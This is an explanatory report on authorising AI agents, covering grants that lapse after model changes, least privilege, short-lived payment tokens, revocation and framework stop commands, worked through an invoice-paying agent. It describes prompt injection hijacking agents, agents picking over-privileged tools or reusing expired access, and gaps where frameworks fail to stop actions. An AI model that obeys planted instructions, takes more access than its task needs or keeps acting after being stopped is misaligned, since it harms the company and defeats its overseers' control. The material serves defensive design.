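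A person who accepts B may not have accepted everything in it, since people often set a limit higher than they expect an agent to go, partly because they trust that particular agent. The manager who set a cap of 10,000 euros expected model A to use it for genuine invoices. If the manager would accept any model within the same limits, the envelope can list every change of model, and the grant will survive them all.

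### Six classes of change

Zhang and Zhang describe six classes of change that can make a grant out of date. The examples here apply these classes to the invoice agent.

| Class | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, edited instructions or updated memory | Assess the agent again, and continue only if the envelope lists this kind of change |
| Capability | A new tool or credential, or new code behind an old tool | Work out the possible effects again, then reduce access or request a limited new grant |
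| Delegation | Framework Y starts a helper agent to search the mailbox | Give the helper only what its part of the task needs |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from matching invoices to paying them | Activate payment authority only for that phase |
| Trust context | The agent saves text from a supplier's email as a rule for later payments | Record where the text came from, and review it before actions with serious effects |
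| Enforcement | Framework Y lacks the rule against paying new accounts | Stop, and require someone outside the agent's control to approve the change |

The classes overlap. For example, saving text from an email changes both the agent's control state and its trust context. The classes are a checklist of what to re-examine, and the grant determines what happens next.

Changes in the task and enforcement classes are easy to miss because the agent itself may not change. Checking the tool list would not reveal that the agent had moved from matching to paying. Weakening the enforcement point is more serious because the theorem's guarantee depends on it.

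### Why a good record can't raise the ceiling

Some guidance recommends giving agents more autonomy as they prove themselves. Zhang and Zhang accept this below the ceiling but not as a way to raise the ceiling, mainly because the agent often produces the evidence itself and so has some control over its own promotion.

Suppose the company raises the agent's daily cap from 1,000 to 5,000 euros after 200 payments without a complaint, and to 20,000 after 200 more. An attacker who controls the agent can let it behave well for 400 payments and then steal 20,000 euros in a day. In the worst case, the company's effective daily cap was therefore 20,000 euros from the beginning. Zhang and Zhang prove more generally that if an agent can earn every increase through its own conduct, the guaranteed limit is the highest one.

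To guarantee a lower limit, the company must make at least one step depend on something the agent can't produce, such as a manager's signature or a test that somebody else runs. The manager can still consider the agent's record when deciding whether to issue a new grant with a higher limit.

A good record is even weaker evidence after a change of model, because the old model's record may not apply to the new one.

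Active authority also tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there, because evidence accumulates and nothing requires the system to reduce access. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This reduces everyday exposure but not the worst case, since the agent can earn the permission again.

### Four proposed measurements

Zhang and Zhang have no data from deployed agents, so it is unknown how often grants outlast the conditions they were made for, or how much their scheme would interrupt real work. They propose replaying the same tasks before and after controlled changes and measuring four things:

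- **Grant persistence rate:** how often an old grant stays in force after a change.
- **Post-mutation unauthorised-effect rate:** how often an action after the change has effects outside the original set.
- **False invalidation rate:** how often a harmless change suspends the grant.
- **Interaction cost:** how often users have to authorise the agent again.

No single figure is enough to judge a system. A system that never suspends a grant has no false invalidations and never interrupts anyone, but it may let a badly changed agent continue. One that suspends the grant after every edit avoids this but interrupts people over harmless changes. Zhang and Zhang also give no general method for choosing the ceiling B, which weakens their guarantee if it is too high and stops useful work if it is too low.

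### Identity for agents that keep learning

In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (July 2026) consider robots that learn while they work. They argue that such an agent needs an identity that doesn't depend on its model's weights, because a hash of the weights is out of date after the first update. They instead identify the agent by a hash of a frozen commitment, which states its purpose, forbidden actions, authority ceiling, capabilities, memory format, permitted bodies, update keys and audit rules.

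The agent may learn freely within the commitment, and a log records the changes while the identity stays the same. Any change that widens the commitment needs the operator's signature and produces a new hash. Qin and colleagues and Zhang and Zhang both want a limit that the agent can't raise, and neither group accepts good conduct as a substitute for authorisation.

They differ most in how they handle gradual change. Under the persistent identity, an agent that has replaced most of its skills over a year keeps its authority as long as the effects of each skill stay within the commitment. This suits a robot whose owner wants it to learn, since an envelope that excluded new memories might suspend it every day. But many small changes can add up to a very different agent without anyone having to review it. An envelope lets the owner choose which kinds of learning should trigger a review.

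The proposals differ less on replacing a model. Qin and colleagues require a signature when the model comes from a new supplier, as they do when the agent moves to a new body. An update from the same supplier appears to count as an ordinary change.

Enforcing the rule on suppliers is harder. Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash a 24-question test of how they handle such rules, and the two models answered identically, so the test couldn't have detected a switch from one to the other. Qin and colleagues built their main example system themselves, and they know of no demonstration that follows one agent through its full working life under the scheme.

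Shajari proposes recalculating the agent's authority after each relevant change instead of checking whether an old grant is still valid. Whenever the authority changes, a counter goes up, and the enforcement point rejects any action approved under an earlier number. For example, if the system approves a trade under number 41 and then reduces the agent's trading limit, the number becomes 42 and the waiting trade needs a new decision. A prototype did this in simulated trading, the only setting Shajari tested.

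For the invoice agent, this could mean that switching to model B automatically lowers the payment cap but leaves its other access unchanged. The work would continue, but somebody would first have to write rules for deciding how much authority to grant based on the evidence. A person would review the new model only if those rules required it.

### An envelope for the invoice agent

The company could write different envelopes for different permissions. Suppose the accounts manager makes one grant for reading mail and orders, and a stricter one for actions that change something, namely sending mail, marking orders and paying invoices.

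| Change | Reading | Sending, marking and paying |
|---|---|---|
| Minor update to the same provider's model | Survives | Survives if the new version first passes a replay of 200 old invoices |
| Switch to another provider | Lapses, because a different company would receive the text of the mail | Lapses, because a different model would choose the actions |
| New framework with the same tools | Lapses until somebody checks where the framework can send data | Lapses until code enforces the old payment rules again |
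| One added tool, which looks up exchange rates | Lapses until somebody checks what the tool sends out | Lapses, because a wrong rate could change the amount paid |
| Edited instructions | Survives | Survives corrections to spelling and layout, and lapses after any other edit |
| Imported memory | Survives | Lapses until somebody removes old approvals and checks any bank details |

Another company could reasonably make different choices. Permission to send mail belongs with the stricter grant because an agent that can read a mailbox and write to anyone can leak the mailbox's contents.

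The manager has to define "minor update" carefully. A list that accepted any GPT-5 model would have kept the grant valid after the move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Luna, despite the jump in successful attacks.

If model B comes from another provider, the planned move involves three rows of the table: a new provider, a new framework and probably imported memory. Both grants would lapse, but one review could cover all three changes.

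The outside services can't enforce these envelopes on their own, so the company could put a small proxy in front of them to hold the credentials and refuse calls after an unlisted change. The proxy would need to get information about changes from a source the agent can't alter, such as the company's deployment records. It would still miss a model change that the provider didn't report.

Changes that are safe individually can be dangerous together, which Zhang and Zhang call compositional drift. Suppose a new version of the model passes the replay, and the company later imports notes that somebody has checked. The new version may follow those notes much more literally than the old one did, and pay an invoice before checking the order because a note describes the invoice as urgent. Neither the replay nor the check of the notes would have revealed this. The company should therefore run its replay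 on the current agent, with every change since the original grant.

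## Least privilege for the new system

The invoice agent is moving to a new provider and a new framework with imported memory, so both of its grants lapse and the accounts manager has to write new ones. Copying the old list of permissions is the quickest way to do this, but it may grant much more than the invoice job requires, because the list shows only what somebody once allowed model A to do.

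### Granted, used and needed permissions

An agent's granted permissions are everything its credentials allow. Its used permissions are those that appear in its logs, and its needed permissions are the smallest set that lets it do its job. Model A's database key lets it read and write every order. Suppose the logs show that model A read orders, marked them as paid and, 14 times in a year, corrected a quantity that looked wrong. Nobody had asked for the corrections, so the job needs, at most, permission to read orders and mark them as paid.

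Most accounts have far more access than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis that found cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. Neither figure is about AI agents, but a company that runs an agent on an existing account gives the agent that account's excess permissions.

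The permissions the agent needs also depend on how the company divides the work. The payments service confirms each transfer, and a short program could use that confirmation to mark the order as paid. Model B would then need no write access to the database. The program would also mark the order if the agent crashed just after paying, which would make a second payment less likely.

The company can work out the other permissions in four steps:

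1. List the outcomes that the job has to produce, such as "each supplier receives the right amount once".
2. For each outcome, choose the narrowest action that achieves it, and check whether ordinary code could take that action instead of the agent.
3. Run the new agent on old invoices with only these permissions, using copies of the real systems, and record every call that the enforcement point refuses.
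4. Look into each refusal, and add a permission only if the agent can't reach the outcome without it.

A ready-made agent may come with its own list of required permissions. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that treats such a list as information for a reviewer. The runtime records which of these permissions the agent lacks and starts it anyway, without granting them.

### Two ways the old logs mislead

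A new list built from model A's logs may include access that model A used but didn't need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents use more access than they need. They prepared 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. All six tools could complete the task, but three had more authority than necessary. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that also opens emails and files.

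The ordinary tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two. If the order database was unreliable last spring, model A's logs may contain many calls to an administrator's tool that the job never required.

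The logs can also omit access that the new agent will need, because the new agent may do the same task differently. Pirch and colleagues noted that the same skill can lead to different tool calls under different models. Suppose model A found suppliers' addresses by searching old mail, while model B looks them up in the supplier table. A permission list built from model A's logs would block the lookup, even though the lookup exposes less data than searching the mailbox. Logs from a few months also miss rare jobs, such as the year-end accounts.

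A new agent can seem to lack permissions when it has enough. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 tasks on eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished only 19.9% of them, mostly because it tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors and stopped, although every one of those tools would have worked on a second call. An administrator who saw so many unfinished tasks might grant the agent more access when it only needed to try again.

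Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests do little to predict how it will choose tools. Yang and colleagues tested a training method that teaches agents to refuse such requests. It cut the harmful-behaviour score of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged tool choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

### How long access should last

The new grant also has to settle how long the agent holds each permission. The table compares three arrangements for payments.

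| | Standing permission | Task-scoped token | Issued at the moment of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A key for up to 10,000 euros a day | A token for this morning's 12 invoices | A token for one payment to one supplier |
| What a hijacked agent can do | Spend up to the cap every day | Misuse the payments in the batch until the token expires | Whatever it can get the issuer to approve |
| Main difficulty | The access is always there | Somebody has to predict what the task needs | The issuer has to make a sound decision every time |

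Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of token. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. GitHub can instead issue an app a token that expires after an hour and covers only named repositories and permissions.

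Surapani and colleagues favour authorising each tool call over granting a broad credential at the start. But they name limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems. Twenty payments of 500 euros may each pass a check that looks at one payment at a time, so the component that issues the tokens must also keep a running total.

### One payment from proposal to expiry

In a just-in-time arrangement, the agent holds no payment credential until it has a particular payment to make.

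1. Model B asks to pay a supplier 1,840 euros for a named invoice. The scaffold has no credential for this, so all it can do is request one.
2. The scaffold proves its identity to the issuer, the service that creates short-lived credentials. It needs a separate identity for this, because it can't use a credential that it hasn't received yet. A stored key would be one more permanent secret to protect, which engineers call the "secret zero" problem, so the scaffold uses a workload identity. That identity should allow the scaffold to make requests and nothing else.
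3. The issuer checks whether the grant is still valid, whether the invoice matches an order, whether staff have confirmed the supplier's bank account and how much the agent has paid today. It looks up these facts itself, because a hostile email could have influenced anything that model B wrote.
4. The issuer creates a token for one payment of 1,840 euros to that account, valid for five minutes.
5. A proxy attaches the token and sends the payment, so the token never enters the model's context.
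6. The token stops working after the payment or after five minutes, whichever comes first.

Framework Y needs its own workload identity. If the company registers it under framework X's identity, the issuer will apply the old agent's grant to it.

Not every payments service can issue such a narrow token. If this one can't, the issuer has to keep the broad key and make the payment itself. This removes the key from the agent, but anyone who breaks into the issuer can do everything the key allows.

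The reply to step 5 might also get lost, leaving it unclear whether the supplier was paid. Zhang's runtime records such an outcome as unknown and doesn't blindly repeat the call when it restarts. The invoice company could likewise refuse to issue a second token for an invoice until somebody has checked the first payment.

Most of the protection comes from the checks in step 3 rather than from short-lived access. If the agent makes 25 payments a day and each token lasts about a minute, payment access exists for less than half an hour a day instead of 24 hours. The risk falls by less than that, because a hijacked agent can also request a token and make a fraudulent payment in seconds.

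### Widening access during a task

An agent sometimes learns what access it needs only as it works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email lists. Until the agent has read the email, nobody can tell that the job involves reading other messages and posting a summary on Slack.

Progent is a system that checks each tool call against a policy, a list of rules about tools and their inputs, and refuses any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything that an attacker could have planted. The language model can then propose changes as new information arrives. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

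A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions, by looking for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If there is one, the change needs approval. In the example, adding the Slack tool needs approval, but limiting Slack messages to one recipient doesn't. If a planted instruction leads the language model to add a tool for emailing strangers, that change needs approval too.

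Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% in AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% in another benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the approval step contributed nothing to these results. Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. The main tests used GPT-4o, an older model. Claude Sonnet 4 was much harder to hijack even without Progent, which reduced its attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

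A company could use the same comparison to check a successor's policy against its predecessor's. However, the solver compares tool calls without measuring how much harm each could do. Replacing "pay" with "propose payment" would count as an expansion, because the old policy didn't include proposals. If framework Y uses different tool names, every call will look new until somebody translates both policies into the same terms.

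### Ending access with the subtask

Temporary access needs a mechanism to end it. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built a monitor called PORTICO that removes a coding agent's access when the subtask that justified it is over. For each task, someone writes a contract stating what the agent can use at the start, what it may request later, which events end that extra access, and what it may never touch.

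In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its tests, then requests a second file that the change also affects. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file and that period of access. When the tests pass, the handle disappears from the agent's tools and PORTICO rejects any attempt to reuse it.

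The model can't extend or end its own access by reporting that a subtask is finished. PORTICO accepts only events from trusted sources, such as a test run that PORTICO started or a person's approval. For the invoice agent, the equivalent event would be the payments service's confirmation. Ending access to a file prevents only further reading and writing, because PORTICO can't make the model forget what it has already read.

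Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same access at the same moments but never removed it. In ten runs, the agent tried to use the access again after the subtask ended. PORTICO blocked all ten attempts, and the other version allowed them all. Because the test was designed to provoke reuse, the result shows the mechanism works but not how often agents reuse old access in normal work.

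### Putting a price on access

Progent and PORTICO control what an agent can do but don't encourage it to prefer less access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose encouraging this with a budget that refills over time. Under their "elastic least privilege", an agent has a small baseline of permissions that don't draw on the budget, and can use the budget to lease more within an outer limit set by its owner. (They call this limit an envelope, but it is closer to Zhang and Zhang's effect ceiling than to a transition envelope.) When a lease expires or the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline.

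Each extra permission has a power of 1 for reading, 3 for writing or 9 for administering. Apart from a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is

cost per minute = total power of extra permissions × 1 / (1 − φ)

φ measures how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. One such combination, based on a rule from Meta, is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send something. The multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The system refuses the third regardless of price.

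In a worked example, an agent fixes a failing build. It reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then adds write access for six minutes at 14, for a total of 93 units. Requesting both permissions at the start for 20 minutes would have cost 240. The figures come from a simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea, so they aren't evidence that agents would respond to prices.

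The rule about combinations is hard to apply to the invoice agent because it reads strangers' emails in a mailbox full of private correspondence, sends mail and makes payments. A new session wouldn't help if the agent read the same mailbox again. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest either having an owner approve each exception or using a trusted step to pass cleaned data to a separate session. The company could have a clerk approve each payment, or have one agent extract amounts and order numbers for another that never sees the mail.

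Under the proposal, an audit flags a permission for addition to the baseline if the agent keeps leasing it, and for removal if the agent doesn't use it. The owner decides, because frequent use shows that a permission is useful but not that it is safe to hold permanently. After a change of model, the company should restart the usage count, since the old count reflects the previous model's behavior.

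### Telling the model which tools are powerful

Parkinson and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea in their 544-task study of eight models. They added a label to each tool, such as "write, cost 3/10", but imposed no budget and blocked nothing. They also tried instructing the models in writing to use the minimum permissions and to retry at the same level after an error.

Labels alone reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed those choices. When Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels alone, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool and succeeded. The table shows how often five of the models finished a task without using a powerful tool.

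| Model | No guidance | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude did better with the instruction alone, so guidance that suited model A may not be best for model B. Neither this study nor Yang and colleagues' covers the newest models, which may choose differently. Even with the best guidance, Qwen3.5-397B failed to finish without a powerful tool in almost half of the tasks. Leaving out a powerful tool that the agent doesn't need is safer than labeling it.

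### What narrower access costs

Too little access can make an agent almost useless. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 37 coding tasks, many of which required a file outside the agent's initial permissions.

| Access | Tasks completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 97% | 92% |
| Fixed narrow set | 21% | 100% |
| Narrow set with temporary additions (PORTICO) | 87% | 100% |

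The temporary additions recovered most of the lost work, though about one run in eight still failed. The contract that PORTICO enforced also defined what counted as a violation, which makes the perfect record less impressive. In tests on real code repositories with several models, agents completed 31 of 42 runs under PORTICO and all 42 under the version that never removed access. In a separate set of 14 tasks on those repositories, the agent finished every task and did nothing forbidden, whether it had full access or ran under PORTICO, so narrower access made no measurable difference there.

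Reviewing requests for more access takes a person's attention. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been legitimate, so the figure doesn't prove that people were careless, but someone who approves nearly every request can easily miss a bad one.

Progent needed approval for only 6% of policy changes in AgentDojo. The rate might be higher elsewhere, because Shi and colleagues had already allowed all the harmless read-only tools. Grouping requests also helps. In the simulation of elastic least privilege, a hijacked agent asked for access to 22 private repositories when it was supposed to be summarising issues. The owner received one request listing all 22, which looks far more suspicious than 22 separate prompts.

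The invoice company can require a clerk's approval where a mistake would be expensive. If the clerk spends two minutes on each of 25 proposed payments a day, the checks take 50 minutes. Checking each of the agent's 500 daily model calls would take much longer, and most of those calls involve only harmless reading.

### New permissions for model B

The manager can now write a grant based on the job. At first, Model B can only read invoices and orders and propose payments, and a clerk makes the payments. The grant's ceiling includes small payments to confirmed suppliers, but this permission stays inactive until the agent passes a set of tests.

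| Access | Model A | Model B at first | Model B after the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read everything and write to anyone | Read the invoice folder and write to addresses on suppliers' records | No change |
| Order database | Read and write every order | Read orders and supplier records | No change |
| Marking orders as paid | Done by the agent | Done by a program when the payments service confirms a transfer | No change |
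| Payments | Standing key for up to 10,000 euros a day | Proposals only | One-payment tokens for up to 500 euros each and 2,000 euros a day, for confirmed suppliers |
| Approval for small payments | A clerk's standing permission | Not imported | Replaced by the issuer's checks |
| Supplier portal | Password in the agent's memory | None; a clerk downloads the invoices | No change |

The mail provider's token may not be able to restrict recipients or folders, in which case a proxy has to enforce those limits. Even after the tests, the agent can still only propose larger invoices.

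The agent must not be able to influence the tests. Somebody outside the team that built the agent chooses 200 old invoices and adds 100 bad ones, which are duplicates or contain altered bank details or hidden instructions. The agent works on copies of the company's systems and has no access to the expected answers. The test copy of the payments service records what the agent tried to pay, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. The manager reviews the results and signs before the issuer starts creating payment tokens.

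If the agent pays none of the 100 bad invoices, the company can be 95% confident that it would pay fewer than about 3% of invoices like them. At a rate of 3%, a fraudster who sent 50 could still expect one or two to be paid. The requirement for a confirmed account should stop most of these payments, and the cap limits the loss from the rest. An error that went unnoticed from Monday to Friday could now cost at most 10,000 euros, compared with 50,000 under the old key.

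## Revoking the old system's credentials

The new grant limits model B but doesn't change the old agent's access. Framework X's folder still contains a working payments key. A forgotten scheduled job could start the old agent again, or somebody could copy the folder. So the company has to revoke the old access and check that it no longer works.

### Revocation and similar measures

Revoking a credential makes it invalid before it would have expired. Four related measures are easy to confuse with it:

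- **Expiry** ends a credential at a time the issuer set in advance.
- **Rotation** replaces a secret with a new one for the same account. The old secret keeps working until somebody cancels it. Framework X reads its refresh token from the vault, so if the company rotates the token but leaves X's vault login in place, X simply picks up the new one.
- **Suspension** blocks access in a way that somebody can undo.
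- **Deletion** removes a copy or a record. The credential itself keeps working, and deleting the agent's account record may destroy evidence that an auditor needs.

### Four states and a list of triggers

Surapani and colleagues recommend giving every agent identity one of four states, partly so that nobody revokes an identity by deleting it and loses the audit records. The table applies these states to the old invoice agent.

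| State | The agent | Its credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | Has an owner, a purpose and a list of permitted tools | Not yet in use |
| Active | Processes invoices | Work within the grant |
| Suspended | Waits while the manager reviews a change | Blocked, but somebody can restore them |
| Retired | Has no further work | Revoked, with a record of what they allowed |

They recommend revoking credentials when a task ends, a workflow is cancelled, a tool is removed, the prompt or model changes, memory is poisoned, a credential leaks, the pattern of calls is unusual or an injection is detected. They also recommend a new approval or different permissions when somebody adds a tool, changes a tool's description or delegates work to a helper agent.

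These triggers differ in urgency. A thief can use a leaked key immediately, so the company should cancel it at once. A new model version may justify only a suspension, or no action if the transition envelope lists that kind of change.

Some events can trigger revocation automatically. In Ganesan's hardware-key design, a credential ends if the running environment fails a repeated attestation or the signed record of the agent's actions has a break. The design can also destroy the agent's keys when the company's login system sends a notice through OpenID Shared Signals, a standard for passing on security events.

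### What revocation does to each credential

An API key is usually simple to revoke. The service checks the key on each call, so once somebody cancels it, the service can refuse the next call from any copy, including the one in the old error log. Surapani and colleagues describe revocation of these keys as manual and irregular, so the main risk is that nobody does it. If other programs share the key, the company has to give them new keys first.

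Under the IETF's standard on token revocation, a client can ask the authorisation server to revoke a refresh token. The server should then also invalidate access tokens from the same grant, if it can. Revoking only an access token may leave the refresh token valid, which would let the scaffold fetch another access token. The company should therefore revoke the refresh token first.

A self-contained access token includes its scope, its expiry time and the issuer's signature. A service can check it without contacting the issuer, and so may still accept a token that the issuer has revoked. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) describes handling this by sending services separate revocation notices or by making the credentials short-lived. The issuer could also replace its signing key, but once services stopped accepting the old key, every other agent's tokens would fail too.

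Other services check each token with the issuer. Under the IETF's token introspection standard, the service sends the token to the authorisation server, which reports whether it is active. Revocation then takes effect at the next call, unless the service saves replies to reduce traffic. If it saves each reply for 60 seconds, a revoked token can keep working for up to that long.

The service also needs a rule for when it can't reach the issuer. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) proposes refusing all actions with serious consequences until fresh information is available. The invoice company could adopt this rule for payments and still allow reading during a short outage.

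A certificate links a public key to an identity. Services can check whether a certificate has been revoked by downloading a list or asking the issuer, but some don't check. *Application of Public Ledgers to Revocation in Distributed Access Control* (2016) notes that most systems revoke certificates but not keys, and that usually only the issuer can revoke a certificate. Framework X could therefore get a new certificate for the same key unless the issuer prevents it. According to Deochake's *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026), certificates issued under SPIFFE typically last an hour and are left to expire. To stop their renewal, the company has to remove framework X's registration.

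### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between the order to revoke and the moment when the old access stops working. For self-contained tokens, it has two parts:

exposure window = propagation delay + remaining token life

The propagation delay is how long the revocation order takes to reach every server that issues tokens. The remaining life is how long the newest token stays valid after that.

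Suppose the company revokes the mailbox's refresh token at 12:00, effective immediately, and the old agent got its last access token at 11:59. If access tokens last 60 minutes, that one works until 12:59, and a hijacked agent making 20 calls a minute can make 1,180 more calls. If they last 5 minutes, it works until 12:04, and the agent can make 80 more.

If the order takes two minutes to arrive, the agent can renew its token just before 12:02. The table shows both cases.

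| Token life | Last token at 11:59, no delay | Last token just before 12:02, two-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 59 minutes, 1,180 calls | 62 minutes, 1,240 calls |
| 5 minutes | 4 minutes, 80 calls | 7 minutes, 140 calls |

The delay adds little to the window for a 60-minute token but nearly doubles it for a 5-minute one. If the mail service also receives a notice of the revocation, the window ends when the notice arrives.

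Short windows can still allow a lot of activity. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that if agents make 100 calls a second, a 60-second window allows about 6,000 unauthorised calls. A limit on the number or value of actions helps because it doesn't depend on how fast the agent works.

Short-lived tokens also have drawbacks. An agent with 5-minute tokens has to renew them 12 times as often as one with one-hour tokens, and it loses access within 5 minutes if the issuer goes down.

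### Ending access by stopping a signal

Deochake proposes a way to shorten the window when an agent has started many helpers. The parent agent signs a small message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, such as every 10 seconds. Each helper attaches a recent heartbeat to its requests. The service checks the signature with a stored public key and refuses heartbeats that are too old by its own clock. The company can revoke all the helpers by stopping the parent's heartbeats, without messaging the helpers or the services.

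If H is the interval between heartbeats, M is their maximum permitted age and E is the largest difference between the clocks, then

exposure window ≤ M + H + E

With a 10-second interval, a maximum age of 30 seconds and accurate clocks, the limit is 40 seconds. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. The hijacked invoice agent could make about 13 calls in that time.

In a test with real language models, Deochake stopped a parent agent while five helpers were working. With ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens, the helpers made 175 more calls in the next 44.7 seconds, and their tokens would have worked for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. In another test, a prompt injection told a helper to ignore authentication errors. The helper kept trying, but the check refused all 10 attempts.

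Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, based on comparing 40 seconds with the lifetime of a one-hour token that nobody actively revokes. Compared with a 5-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

The design also stops legitimate work if heartbeats don't arrive, and a whole group of helpers would freeze after about 40 seconds without them. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. The design can't detect that an agent is misbehaving, so any delay before somebody notices adds to the damage. If an attacker steals the parent's signing key, the company has to tell every service to stop accepting it.

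The invoice company probably can't persuade its payments service to check heartbeats, but its own proxy could check them. Framework Y would need a new heartbeat key, because using the old one would let any remaining helpers of framework X keep working.

### What a revoked token leaves behind

Work started with a token may continue even after every service refuses that token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that reserves a resource and puts a task in a queue. The operator then successfully cancels the agent and revokes its token, and the agent's process exits, but a remote worker later takes the task from the queue and uses the reservation.

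The table applies their analysis to the invoice agent.

| What the company sees | What this establishes | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The framework confirms a cancellation | It received the request to stop | A payment call that has already started goes through |
| The agent's process exits | That process has ended | A helper on another machine keeps working |
| The authorisation server revokes the token | Services that check its status refuse it | A helper uses its own token, or a queued email goes out |
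| The mail service has no work left for the agent | Nothing is waiting there | A message from another system starts new work |

Revocation can't reverse an action a service has already accepted. In *AID-Guard* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, a revocation blocks later requests but doesn't cancel one that has already gone to the provider. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) says that revocation also can't recall information somebody has already received, so if the old agent sent supplier records to a stranger, the company can only deal with the consequences.

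Revoking a grant doesn't always justify cancelling queued work. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before its manager loses the grant that authorized the export. The system should refuse the export if it depended entirely on that grant, but may allow it if the agent also has an independent one. To tell the difference, the system needs a record of who granted what, not just a list of the agent's current permissions.

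Accounts that the old agent opened itself, such as the one on the supplier portal, also survive.

### Stop commands in agent frameworks

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether frameworks really stop an agent's actions. The study covered LangGraph (Python and JavaScript), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan replaced the language model with small fixed programs and recorded when each action took effect.

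In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread could finish its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, this happened even with a tool that didn't use a separate thread. Cancellation worked in three of the Python frameworks when the tool was written so that Python could interrupt it. A company can therefore lose a working stop command by rewriting a tool, even if it keeps the same framework and model.

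Approval pauses had a similar gap. Five of the six frameworks could pause for approval before an action, but in all five, if the agent had started two actions together and one needed approval, the other went ahead during the pause. The old invoice agent might email a supplier while a clerk was still deciding whether to stop the run.

These tests show what the frameworks allow, but not how often it causes harm. Khan also ran real models on tasks designed to trigger the approval gap, and actions got through in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, which avoided the gap.

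Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a gate outside the framework through which every action must pass. Once somebody cancels a run, the gate blocks the run's remaining actions. It prevented every failure found in the tests and added about a millisecond per change. But it can't stop an action that bypasses it, such as a direct call with a copied key.

Later software has similar limits. *Airlock* (2026) notes that version 0.24.0 of the OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't stop some running tools, and that an MCP server may ignore a request to cancel. Killing the process is more forceful, but it can also leave work running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a case where killing a run at the wrong moment during startup left its command running.

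It also recommends withdrawing an agent's open approval requests when the agent stops. Otherwise, a clerk might approve a payment on Monday for an agent the company retired the previous Friday.

### Helpers with more than one source of authority

Revoking the credentials of all an agent's helpers can cut off work that someone else authorised. Suppose the invoice agent and an expenses agent both use a helper that searches the mailbox, and the helper uses a translation agent run by another company. Retiring the invoice agent should leave the helper and the translation agent with the access they have through the expenses agent.

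Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat each delegation as a link in a graph. When somebody withdraws a link, the agents that should lose access are

reach(G) − reach(G without the link)

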